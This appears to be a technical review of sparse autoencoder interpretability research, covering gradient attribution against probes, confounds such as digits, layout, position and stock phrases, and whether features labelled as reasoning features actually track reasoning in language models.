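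| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median size of attribution relative to probe coefficient (steering) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Gradient predicts the sign of an ablation's effect | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Probe predicts the sign | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation of gradient prediction with actual ablation effect | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
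| Correlation of probe prediction with actual ablation effect | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The first row means that the probe coefficient was typically 22 to 36 times as large as the attribution. Noise alone could make coefficients from such small groups look too large. To test this, Guo and colleagues simulated coefficients that differed from the attributions only by noise. The median ratio of attribution to coefficient would then have been between 7 and 23%, and none of the 20,000 simulations for any model gave a ratio as low as the real one. Noise could, however, explain why the two often had opposite signs. Among the 141 pairs where both were clearly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

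They then steered with 380 features chosen for having the largest probe coefficients. In all 380 cases, the attribution was closer than the coefficient to the measured effect, and the median coefficient was 130 to 400 times too large. But the steps were tiny and typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. A gradient has to be accurate for small enough steps, so this result is better evidence about the probes than about the usefulness of gradients.

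Ablation is a harder test because it removes the feature's whole activation. When ablation had an effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91 to 97% of cases. The probe managed only 17 to 35%, which is worse than chance, partly because zero predictions were scored as wrong and the probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the final token. Probes that used an average over all the prompt's tokens almost never predicted zero, but they still predicted effects several times larger than attribution did, and disagreed with its sign for 16 to 54% of pairs. In the two Gemma models, gradients predicted the direction of an effect well, but their correlation with its size was only moderate.

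In the "In Turkey, people commonly speak" example from these experiments, ablating FDFI's top-ranked feature did almost nothing, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability of "Turkish" by 5 percentage points. The gradients had predicted both results closely. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the 23rd-ranked feature again had the larger effect, but raised the probability of the right answer by only 1.4 and 0.7 percentage points. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing the results. Their rule required a set of features selected by attribution to have a larger effect than FDFI's set, and only this combination of model and task qualified.

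The rankings are better evidence of how common such cases are. Guo and colleagues checked whether each method ranked the selected feature with the largest steering effect first, in 28 combinations of model and task. With the smallest steps they compared, attribution did so in all 28, FDFI in 4 and the probe coefficient in 2. Picking at random would have succeeded about 3 times. Attribution's count fell to 16 when the step equalled a feature's maximum activation and to 5 at five times that amount, but FDFI's count never exceeded 4. So although FDFI had found features that help to predict the output, its ranking was little better than chance at identifying the most effective one to steer with.

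The attributions and steering effects in that comparison came from the same prompts. In a separate test, the researchers used some prompts to select up to ten features per task and ablated them together on other prompts. Features selected by attribution had a larger average effect than those selected by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations, as expected, since the researchers had selected the attribution sets to maximise this effect. Attribution also had a larger effect than class-mean differences, the method closest to ordinary contrastive selection, in 24 of the 28, but the two had about equally large effects on Gemma-2-2B. It had a larger effect than FDFI in 23, but the uncertainty over tasks was too large to establish a general difference.

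These results come from one layer per model and short prompts with known answers, and only 23 of the 756 pairs are from Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers repeated part of the analysis with a second SAE at the same layer for three of the models and again found attributions far smaller than the probe coefficients. They limit their claim to the effect of a specified edit. A large attribution does not show that a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour.

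### Gradients remove the ambiguity but have their own errors

Proposition 1 limits what a method can conclude from activations and outputs alone. Interpretability researchers can learn more because they also have the model's weights, so they can compute the gradient at each prompt, or make the edit and see what happens. Guo and colleagues use gradients to compute attributions, which takes one backward pass (the calculation that yields the gradient) per prompt. The limit still applies to someone who has only a published list of top-activating features.

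The gradient is reliable only for small edits. When Guo and colleagues steered by an amount equal to a feature's maximum activation, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 4 to 24% of FDFI's features. At five times that amount, the share rose to 65 to 74%. Editing many features at once can cause similar errors. On the Italy prompt, the summed gradient predictions for each of two sets of ten features suggested that ablating the set would raise the probability of "Italian", but both ablations lowered it.

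In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of this error to the layers after the edit. The leading error is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the edit and H now stands for the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. Computing this term and adding it to the attribution takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. In the x²/4 example, an active prompt has a gradient of 1 and an edit of −2, so the attribution is −2. The correction is ½ × (−2)² × ½ = 1, which gives the true effect of −1.

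They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the attribution to get a warning score. A score near zero means the attribution is probably accurate, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In this example, the score is 0.5. For large edits, a single correction can overshoot, so they split the edit into several steps and correct each one. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. An SAE's encoder can introduce extra curvature, which they leave to future work.

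Activation data can still be a good guide to which features to test. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a linear probe that tracks truth in the model's activations. They ranked SAE features by how closely their decoder directions matched the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature, as measured by gradients. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, but chance would give fewer than one.

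Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1% for 16 random features. The shared features had a smaller advantage on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had kept out of the ranking, at 12% against 8.5%. They then selected 16 features by combining the probe's direction with how active each feature was, without using the model's gradients. Ablating these changed 17.6% of answers, more than ablating the 16 shared features did. This is consistent with Proposition 1, which means only that activation data can't guarantee such a result, so the ablation is still needed to confirm it.

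Better prompts can also make activation data more informative. In the two-feature example, one text with activations (1, 0) would distinguish a model that computes x₁ from one that computes x₂, because the first would output 1 and the second 0. For a language model, this means finding or writing texts where one property appears without another that usually accompanies it, such as many numbers but no arithmetic.

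## Features that track numbers, formatting, syntax and length

Suppose a researcher wants to find the features that cause a model's wrong answers. She collects 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and ranks features by how much more often they are active on the wrong ones. The model makes most of its mistakes on questions that ask for a number, so 80 of the wrong answers contain digits, compared with 20 of the right ones. Digits are then a confound, because a feature could rank high just by responding to digits.

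One feature activates at the same strength on every answer that contains a digit, and on no others. Its average activation differs between the two sets by 1.5 standard deviations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) follows a convention that counts 0.8 as a large difference. The feature ranks near the top, and the researcher may well label it "mistakes".

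Another feature really does track mistakes, though imperfectly. It is active on 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, whether or not they contain digits. Its overall difference is also 60 percentage points, so the ranking can't tell the two features apart. Comparing answers within the digit and no-digit groups can:

| Answers compared | Digit feature active on wrong / right answers | Mistake feature active on wrong / right answers |
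|---|---|---|
| All (100 wrong, 100 right) | 80% / 20% | 70% / 10% |
| With digits (80 wrong, 20 right) | 100% / 100% | 70% / 10% |
| Without digits (20 wrong, 80 right) | 0% / 0% | 70% / 10% |

The digit feature's difference vanishes within each group, while the other feature's difference remains.

Even with this control, a feature that responds to long numbers will activate differently on right and wrong answers in the digit group if the wrong ones contain longer numbers. If every wrong answer had digits and no right answer did, the comparison would be impossible and the researcher would have to write new questions. The control also tests only the feature's label, not whether the feature contributes to the mistakes.

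### Digits and other specific tokens

Many features respond to particular words or characters. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2026) points to a feature in Gemma 2 2B for the word "The" at the start of a sentence. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) describes features in a late layer of the same model that are each tied to a single initial letter. One is active on 13% of tokens, and 91 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with I. Refusals often begin with "I", so a feature like this could rank high when a researcher compares refusals with other answers, and she could mistake it for a refusal feature. She can check by testing the feature on refusals reworded to begin differently and on other answers that begin with "I".

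Features that track a number in the prompt can have little effect on the model's output. An informal report by a single author, which an online forum declined to publish, describes a Gemma 4 model trained to adopt a personality from numeric tags, such as a neuroticism of 0.90. When the author varied the number over ten settings, some features at the number's position in the prompt tracked it with correlations of around 0.9. Steering with these features changed the model's personality little or not at all, although they had seemed to be its internal setting for neuroticism. They also resembled ordinary features for numerals, scores and measurements. Steering with a direction computed from the difference between anxious and calm prompts did change the personality, and that direction consisted mostly of other features.

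The author concludes that the number features respond to the tag but don't contribute to the behaviour. However, across 90 answers, the neuroticism number in the tag had almost no correlation (−0.015) with the neuroticism expressed in the answers, so in that test there was little effect on personality for any feature to cause. The same separation did not appear for refusal, where the features that detected the relevant prompts overlapped substantially with those that changed the behaviour.

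A simpler control would test the feature on a price containing the same number and on a description of neuroticism containing no number. A feature that tracks the number should respond only to the price, and one that tracks neuroticism should respond only to the description.

### Markup and layout

Models often lay out good and bad answers differently, so a feature for layout can look like a feature for quality. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* when they looked for features of good reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B. They started with a public collection of answers from reinforcement learning, a form of training that gives each answer a numerical reward. They kept 1,000 answers with a reward of at least 2 as "good reasoning" and 1,000 with at most 0.5 as "bad reasoning". Then they trained an SAE on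 the model's activations for these answers, without using the reward in its loss, and looked for features that differed between the two groups.

The selected features separated the groups well. Nagilla and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and approaches 1 when they are far apart. The score was 0.79 on a two-dimensional map of the selected features, but only 0.005 across all 16,384 features.

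The answers also differed in form. Among good answers, 99% put the final result in a box, compared with 69% of bad ones. All the good answers closed their reasoning section properly, compared with 83% of the bad ones. The median good answer was 1,211 words long, and the median bad one was 453.

To test how well such differences could distinguish good answers from bad ones, the researchers trained classifiers on the text, without any activations. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

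| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.84 |
| Text without digits | 0.85 |
| Text without answer and structure cues | 0.83 |
| Length, closed reasoning section and boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation largely reflects whether an answer is complete and well formed. They also tried an SAE someone else had trained on ordinary text. None of its features passed their selection threshold, and even its 50 most different features gave a silhouette score of 0.02. They therefore think their own SAE scored 0.79 because they trained it, selected its features and measured the separation all on the same answers.

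The results show that the selected features can't be called reasoning features without further tests. They are weaker evidence that the features track completeness. Removing the answer and structure cues barely lowered the text classifier's score, so the two groups must also differ in their other words, and some of those differences may reflect better reasoning. The 0.70 for the three structural cues is also uncertain by ±0.20. A more direct test would compare the features' activations on the roughly 990 good and 690 bad answers that are boxed. Digits made no difference here, so it is worth testing a suspected confound before treating it as the explanation.

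Changing only the layout of a text is another way to test a feature. Sun and colleagues found features whose activity correlated with the distance from the last line break. When they added extra line breaks as formatting, the features did not respond to them, which ruled out the simplest explanation, that the features counted tokens since the last line-break character. The features seem to track where a paragraph really begins.

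### Punctuation and grammar

A behaviour can change the grammar of a text as well as its content. Refusals use the first person and negation ("I can't"), while instructions such as recipes use commands ("Heat the oil"). A feature for negated verbs would therefore separate refusals from recipes, and a researcher might label it "refusal". Testing the feature on negated sentences that refuse nothing, such as "I can't find my keys", would show that the label is wrong, because the feature would activate on those too.

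SAE features carry a lot of grammatical information. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), a probe trained on SAE features identified parts of speech with 88% accuracy. A control probe trained on random labels, similar to Hewitt and Liang's, reached only 54%. If one set of texts contains more verbs than another, that difference alone can move grammatical features up a contrastive ranking.

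Such features can also dominate a ranking by activation. Bhalla and colleagues joined a Latin passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and an English passage from the *Bhagavad Gita*. The five most active features of an existing type of SAE included features labelled as sentence endings, the word "the" and code syntax, although the passages had nothing to do with code. The researchers also trained an SAE with an extra loss term that encourages a fifth of its features to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. Its top five included features for non-English text and for worship, and their activity changed from one passage to the next.

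*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows how to control for grammar, length and position together. It uses 32,000 prompts, each with a subject and a distracting noun, in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. For example, a prompt might begin "The author near the windows", which calls for "is". Changing "author" to "authors" changes the right verb to "are", but changing "windows" to "window" leaves it as "is". A feature that registers any plural noun should respond to both changes, while a feature for the subject's number should respond only to the first.

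The study keeps only prompts that have the same number of tokens and matching words in the same positions. It also selects features on some sentence templates and tests them on others, so a feature that depends on the wording of one template will fail the test.

### Position and length

Some behaviours tend to occur late in a text. For example, a model may give in to a request only after the user has repeated it several times. A feature that is more active later in any conversation will be more active when the model gives in, and a researcher may label it "compliance under pressure". She can test this label by measuring the feature at equally late points in conversations where the model doesn't give in.

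Some features track position. Sun and colleagues searched for them among the features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, they projected the residual stream onto each feature's decoder direction and correlated the result with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. They classed a feature as tracking position if the rank correlation was above 0.4 or below -0.4. Features for position within a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while features for position in the whole text occurred throughout the model.

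Answer length can make a feature seem associated with a behaviour even if the feature responds to nothing in particular. Suppose a feature is active on a random 1% of tokens. A 100-token answer then has a 63% chance of activating it at least once, and a 300-token answer has a 95% chance. If answers that show the behaviour tend to be longer, the feature will activate in a larger share of them than of other answers.

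How researchers combine activations across tokens affects this problem but doesn't remove it. In the example, the feature's total activation is on average three times as high in the longer answers, while its mean activation per token is the same. But length still affects a per-token mean if a feature becomes more active later in the text, because a longer answer has more late tokens. Ma and colleagues take the maximum over tokens, partly because it is less sensitive to length, though a longer answer still has more chances to reach a high maximum.

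The safest control is to compare texts of the same length, as Guo and colleagues did with their prompts. Cutting every answer to the same number of tokens also works, unless the behaviour happens at the end.

A feature that tracks position may still affect the output. Sun and colleagues point out that a model has to know how far it is into a sentence to predict a full stop. They also found that ablating some of the frequently active features whose activations were hard to interpret from the text changed how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, much more than ablating random features did. Such a feature could rank among the most active for almost any behaviour and affect the output without being specific to that behaviour.

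### Topic

Harmful requests are often about weapons or drugs, so a researcher who compares them with requests for recipes and travel tips will find features that activate on chemistry. If she labels one of these features "harmful intent", she will wrongly expect it to be inactive on a pharmacology exam. She can control for this by comparing harmful and harmless requests about the same subject.

Even a topic label that fits a feature in one text may not fit it in another. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found features that stay active over long stretches of text but seem to stand for different things in different texts. These features come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. The two features of one pair tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another.

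The researchers steered the model with each feature of a pair and asked a language model to judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that steered best, the judge found the answer unclear in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these features have a constant meaning that is hard to put into words. Either way, the examples used to label a feature should come from many documents.

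### Stock phrases

Some behaviours have phrases that usually go with them. For example, a model often writes "wait" when it drops one approach and tries another, so a feature that responds only to that word can look like a feature for changing one's mind. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between the word and the behaviour with two sentences. In one, the speaker finds a route blocked and suggests trying another, without saying "wait". In the other, someone asks a visitor to wait by the entrance, with no change of plan.

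Wang and colleagues used this contrast as a control. A language model wrote 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (revising an earlier choice). The researchers used 400 of each kind to select a feature and kept the other 100 for testing. They then had two versions made of each test passage. The first kept the reasoning and the broad topic but removed the familiar phrases. The second removed the reasoning but kept the topic, the approximate length and some of the words that had activated the features. A feature for backtracking should be active on the first version and inactive on the second. Ma and colleagues also separate words from reasoning, by inserting words typical of reasoning into ordinary text and by paraphrasing reasoning text.

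In ordinary SAEs, which encode one token at a time, the selected feature detected backtracking in under 5% of the passages without familiar phrases. An SAE trained on the average activation over a whole passage detected it in 66%. But the test was especially hard for the token-level features because the researchers had removed the words those features responded to.

The results also depended on how token scores were combined. When the feature's activations were first averaged within blocks of 128 tokens, one token-level SAE detected 31 percentage points fewer of the original backtracking passages. It also became 24 points better at ignoring passages that had only the wording of backtracking. The test can show that a particular feature depends on stock phrases, but it is less reliable for comparing types of SAE.

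### SAEs trained on longer passages

Wang and colleagues also estimated how common such features are. They drew 1,000 features at random from each of several SAEs trained on Qwen3.5-9B. For each feature, a language model read ten passages from different documents that strongly activated the feature. A feature passed if one concept fitted at least six of the passages and no surface rule could explain the pattern. The surface rules covered exact tokens, fixed phrases, named entities, boilerplate, markup, punctuation, local syntax and the spelling of computer code.

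In a standard token-level SAE, 172 of the 1,000 features passed, compared with 348 in an SAE trained on average activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens.

Some of the other 828 token-level features fitted no rule of either sort, so they can't all be counted as tracking only surface properties, and the study doesn't give separate totals. The test is also strict, since a feature for one named person or place can fail it even if the feature is useful. The sample gives every feature equal weight, but the most active features on a text are not a random sample of the dictionary, so we can't infer from it what share of a typical list of top-activating features would fail.

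A project that Anthropic's fellowship programme reported in June 2026 also averaged over longer passages. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes many SAE features as "boring" because they concern syntax or the exact words a model used. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) therefore averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages.

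Averaging over tokens might help identify information about the whole answer. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens. Information about digits has a strength of 8 on two tokens and 0 on the rest, while information about the whole answer has a strength of 2 on every token. The digit information has the higher peak, but its average is 0.8, compared with 2 for the information about the whole answer.

Der and colleagues took one case from a collection of real conversations with various chatbots. A user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the chatbot answered 95, when the right answer is 88. They ran this answer through another model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and encoded its activations with both kinds of SAE. The strongest features from the ordinary SAE concerned digits, place values and arithmetic. The strongest feature from the turn-averaged SAE was labelled "Incorrect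 answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". They had ranked the ordinary features by total activation over the answer, which should also favour information present on every token. Since they still found no feature for errors this way, the two SAEs had probably learned different features.

The new label may also be confounded, because all the passages printed for this feature contain wrong answers to such puzzles. If the chatbots in the collection nearly always got these puzzles wrong, a feature that tracks the type of puzzle would produce the same examples, and the language model that wrote the label could have described the mistakes even though the feature doesn't track them. Measuring the feature's activation on the same puzzle answered with 88 would show whether it tracks the mistakes or the type of puzzle. Der and colleagues also chose this case by hand because the contrast was clear.

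They compared the two SAEs more systematically on 2,000 turns, with a language model as judge. Given a list of features, the judge picked the right turn from ten candidates 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often point to particular words. Asked which description of a turn was more complete, it preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time according to Anthropic, while the full paper gives 79.7% for its main comparison. This preference depended on the judge's set-up, and in one of the four they tested it fell to 50.6%, which is no better than chance.

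Both tests measure how well features describe a text, and a better description is still not causal evidence. In the puzzle case, Qwen only read the wrong answer, so its features can't have caused that answer.

Der and colleagues used attribution to estimate how features in earlier turns affected features in later ones. In one conversation, a model went from refusing a request to producing repetitive nonsense. Using turn-averaged features, the researchers traced the repetition back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. When they used ordinary features, they traced it to features for chemical compound names and JSON, a data format, which they describe as having no coherent causal relationship to the output.

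But how sensible an explanation seems doesn't show whether it is correct. The researchers also tested their estimates on 300 other conversations by adding a feature's decoder direction and measuring the change in a later feature. The estimates ranked the measured effects most accurately for ordinary features. They were less accurate for turn-averaged features, even though those features gave the more readable explanation.

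## Do "reasoning" features track reasoning?

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and these chains are full of words such as "wait" and "alternatively". A feature said to track reasoning may therefore be responding to stock phrases like these instead. In 2025, several studies reported features or directions for reasoning and used interventions to support the claim.

### The case for reasoning features

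Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They compared chains of thought from the larger DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary step-by-step solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words that were much more common in the chains of thought. Then they scored each feature i:

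ReasonScore_i = p_i · H_i^0.7 − q_i

Here p_i is the feature's share of all features' average activation near the ten words (from two tokens before to three after), and q_i is its share everywhere else. H_i is 0 for a feature active around only one of the words and 1 for a feature equally active around all ten, so a feature active only around "wait" can't score above zero.

They read texts that activated the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 of the features tracked uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The passages they print include "Wait, here's another idea" and "That doesn't make sense".

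They then steered with each of the 46 features at twice its maximum activation. In a first trial on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 9 features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and 8 lowered it by up to 4 points. They ran further tests on the best nine, and on one that shortened the model's reasoning, using MATH-500, the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The table gives accuracy, followed in brackets by the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens.

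| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| Feature 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| Feature 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| Feature 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| Feature 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Six of the ten features raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, and five of those six also lengthened the reasoning. The largest gain, on AIME, came from a feature that slightly shortened the reasoning, so added length can't explain all the improvement.

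The gains are less certain than they look. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the largest gain is from 16 right answers to 20, and three of the six features added only one right answer. The researchers had also picked the features by their MATH-500 scores, so the later gains on MATH-500 are partly a result of selection. They compared every feature with the same unsteered score, so if that score was low by chance, all the features would look helpful.

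Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in other SAEs. None had a close match in an SAE trained on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary text. Training that SAE further on reasoning text produced matches for only 4% of the features, but using both the reasoning model and reasoning text produced matches for 51 to 60%. This suggests that reasoning training created many of the features. It doesn't show what they track, because the same training taught the model both to reason at length and to write "wait".

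Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, compared 100 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o. They listed behaviours such as deduction and testing examples, and used directions in activation space to steer models towards or away from them. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, intervened on SAE features in mathematical word problems and concluded that chain-of-thought prompting makes a model's reasoning more faithful. According to Ma and colleagues, steering in this line of work led to longer reasoning and greater confidence. A January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, described reasoning behaviours as interpretable directions that researchers can steer.

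### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues tested whether features found by contrastive selection deserve to be called reasoning features. They require a genuine one to meet three criteria:

1. **Reasoning specificity:** it activates reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
2. **Non-spurious correlation:** it does not activate on other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
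3. **Semantic invariance:** its activation stays about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

To find candidates, they took 1,000 chains of thought and 1,000 passages of general text, cut each to at most 64 tokens, and ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between a feature's average activations on the two sets divided by the pooled standard deviation. They kept the top 100 features in each of 22 configurations, which varied the model, the layer, the reasoning dataset and, in two cases, the ranking statistic.

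Even these candidates met the first criterion only loosely. In one configuration, the researchers ranked features by how often each was more active on a random reasoning text than on a random other text. The top 100 features were more active on the reasoning text 67% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The candidates also depended on the dataset. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for a dataset of mathematics problems were also in the top 100 for a dataset of general questions. That overlap is far more than chance would produce, but a feature for reasoning in general should rank high on both datasets, so most candidates probably reflect the subject or style of one dataset.

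### Injecting tokens into ordinary text

For the second criterion, Ma and colleagues tested whether a few words were enough to activate a candidate feature. They found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts, then inserted three of them into ordinary 64-token passages. They put the tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage or replaced existing words with them. They also inserted short phrases and tokens with their usual preceding context. For each feature, they kept the method with the largest effect, again measured by Cohen's d, and counted the feature as token-driven to some degree if d was at least 0.2.

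In the 14 configurations of the main text, 45 to 90% of candidates passed this threshold, with an average of 74%. The abstract gives the same range for all 22 configurations, but the range across all 22 is 43 to 96%. The threshold of 0.2 is a small effect. The share of candidates with a large effect (at least 0.8) averaged 44% in the main configurations, but was at most 8% in the two Gemma 2 models.

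Token injection changes the input, so it provides causal evidence about what activates a feature, but it doesn't show that the feature responds only to the inserted words. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, for example, the candidate features' mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text, so injection reproduced 94% of the difference between ordinary and reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure injection reproduced only 36% of the difference, and something else in the reasoning texts may account for the rest.

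The experiment also needs a control with unrelated tokens, and Ma and colleagues do not describe one. Three stray tokens make a short passage look odd, and some features might respond to that oddness.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some candidates did not respond to injected tokens. Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of these per configuration using the language model Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini received the tokens and passages that most activated a feature and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. In each round, it wrote five passages that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning that had strongly activated the feature.

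The researchers ran these texts through the model under study. A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half its maximum on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended once Gemini had produced three of each, or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the feature using all the results.

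None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations passed, and neither did any in 126 further analyses in the appendices. Gemini was highly confident in 236 of the 248 verdicts. Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down", "I need to figure out" or "We are given". Three examples from Gemma-3-4B show how the counterexamples work:

| Pattern that Gemini identified | Text without reasoning that activated the feature | Reworded reasoning that did not |
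|---|---|---|
| "First, I need to" | Wiping crumbs off a table | Adding 2 marbles to 7 |
| "separately" or "individually" in a list of steps | Packing fragile china | Working out the time from 10:30 to noon |
| Words common in school problems, such as "eggs" and "sharing" | A description of birds in a garden | Dividing 9 toys among 3 siblings |

The first feature is the clearest case. It was equally active on plans to solve a problem and on text about household chores, as long as the phrase appeared, and it was nearly inactive on the same sums when the phrase was absent.

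Other counterexamples depend on Gemini's judgement of what counts as reasoning. One supposed false positive describes someone working out which car tyre needs air, which is simple practical reasoning. In another case, the original text was a train of thought about how to answer a question on recent progress in AI, but the paraphrase only stated that generative AI is advancing rapidly. The feature may have been inactive on the paraphrase because it contained no reasoning. Human readers who didn't know the activations could check whether each text contains reasoning and whether each paraphrase preserves it.

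The standard is also strict. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, and a feature could fail once Gemini found three of each kind, even if the feature was active on most of the other paraphrases. Running the same search on features with well-supported labels, such as one for Arabic script, would show how often even those features pass.

The short passages may also have influenced the results. If the researchers kept the first 64 tokens of each chain of thought, they mostly tested how models begin to reason. Venhoff and colleagues describe this stage as restating the task and giving initial thoughts, and a phrase like "First, I need to" is most likely to appear there. Features for checking or correcting a later step would then have had little chance to rank high.

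### Why sparsity could favour the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn a feature for "wait" but none for reasoning. They write the activation vector on a reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", that is present at strength a in every reasoning text. The vector g is a random mixture of k − 1 other directions and represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. They give the SAE one decoder direction for each of these k directions, all at right angles, so without a sparsity penalty it would reconstruct h perfectly. A penalty of λ moves every activation towards zero by λ/2, and any activation smaller than λ/2 becomes exactly zero.

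Suppose a and b are both 3 and λ is 2, so the cutoff is 1. The cue keeps an activation of 2. If the varied signal is spread over 100 directions, its typical strength in each is 3/√100 = 0.3. Nearly all of these values fall below the cutoff, and the SAE keeps less than 0.1% of the varied signal's energy (the sum of its squared values). If the varied signal were spread over only 4 directions, its typical strength in each would be 1.5, and the SAE would keep about 30% of its energy.

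The theorem states that the expected energy kept from the varied part is at most

b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

so it falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. The researchers prove a similar result for TopK SAEs, which can keep only a few of the many small values.

The theorem relies on several idealisations. It analyses a fixed dictionary, but a trained SAE can learn a single feature for directions that often occur together, as d₄ did in the worked example of the first section. The theorem assumes that no combination of directions is more common than any other, which is unlikely to be true of real reasoning. It also assumes that the cue is the only part that all reasoning texts share. If they shared another stable direction that represented reasoning itself, the SAE would keep it as easily as the cue. So the theorem describes how an SAE could miss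 reasoning, and Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate their experiments.

The theorem also suggests that the experiments could miss reasoning features if an SAE spreads reasoning over many of them. Each feature might fail the three criteria even though together they track reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule this out.

They also did not test the 46 features of Galichin and colleagues as a group. They used the same SAE in two configurations, where 59% and 77% of candidate features responded to injected tokens, but they ranked its features by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore. There is some reason to expect similar results for the 46 features, because ReasonScore is higher for features that activate near particular words.

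### Steering that lowers accuracy

In a small supplementary experiment, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 with its top three candidate features from the mathematics dataset. They used twice each feature's maximum activation, as Galichin and colleagues did.

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
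| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract reports minimal changes, and the main text reports minimal changes or degradations. "Minimal" may fit feature 578, but feature 1053 cut GPQA accuracy by almost two-thirds. The AIME results are less clear because the number of right answers fell only from 8 to 6 for feature 1053 and from 8 to 3 for feature 0.

The drop in the GPQA score shows that adding this much of feature 1053 changes the model's output, but not that it affects reasoning in particular. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of 13.6% suggests that the model often gave no answer that the scoring method could read, perhaps because its text became incoherent or reached the length limit.

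*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing the most active features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B consistently disrupted the formatting of formulas and final-answer boxes. It also made the text longer and less informative when the model was writing out its reasoning. An automatic scorer could mark a badly formatted answer wrong even if the reasoning was sound.

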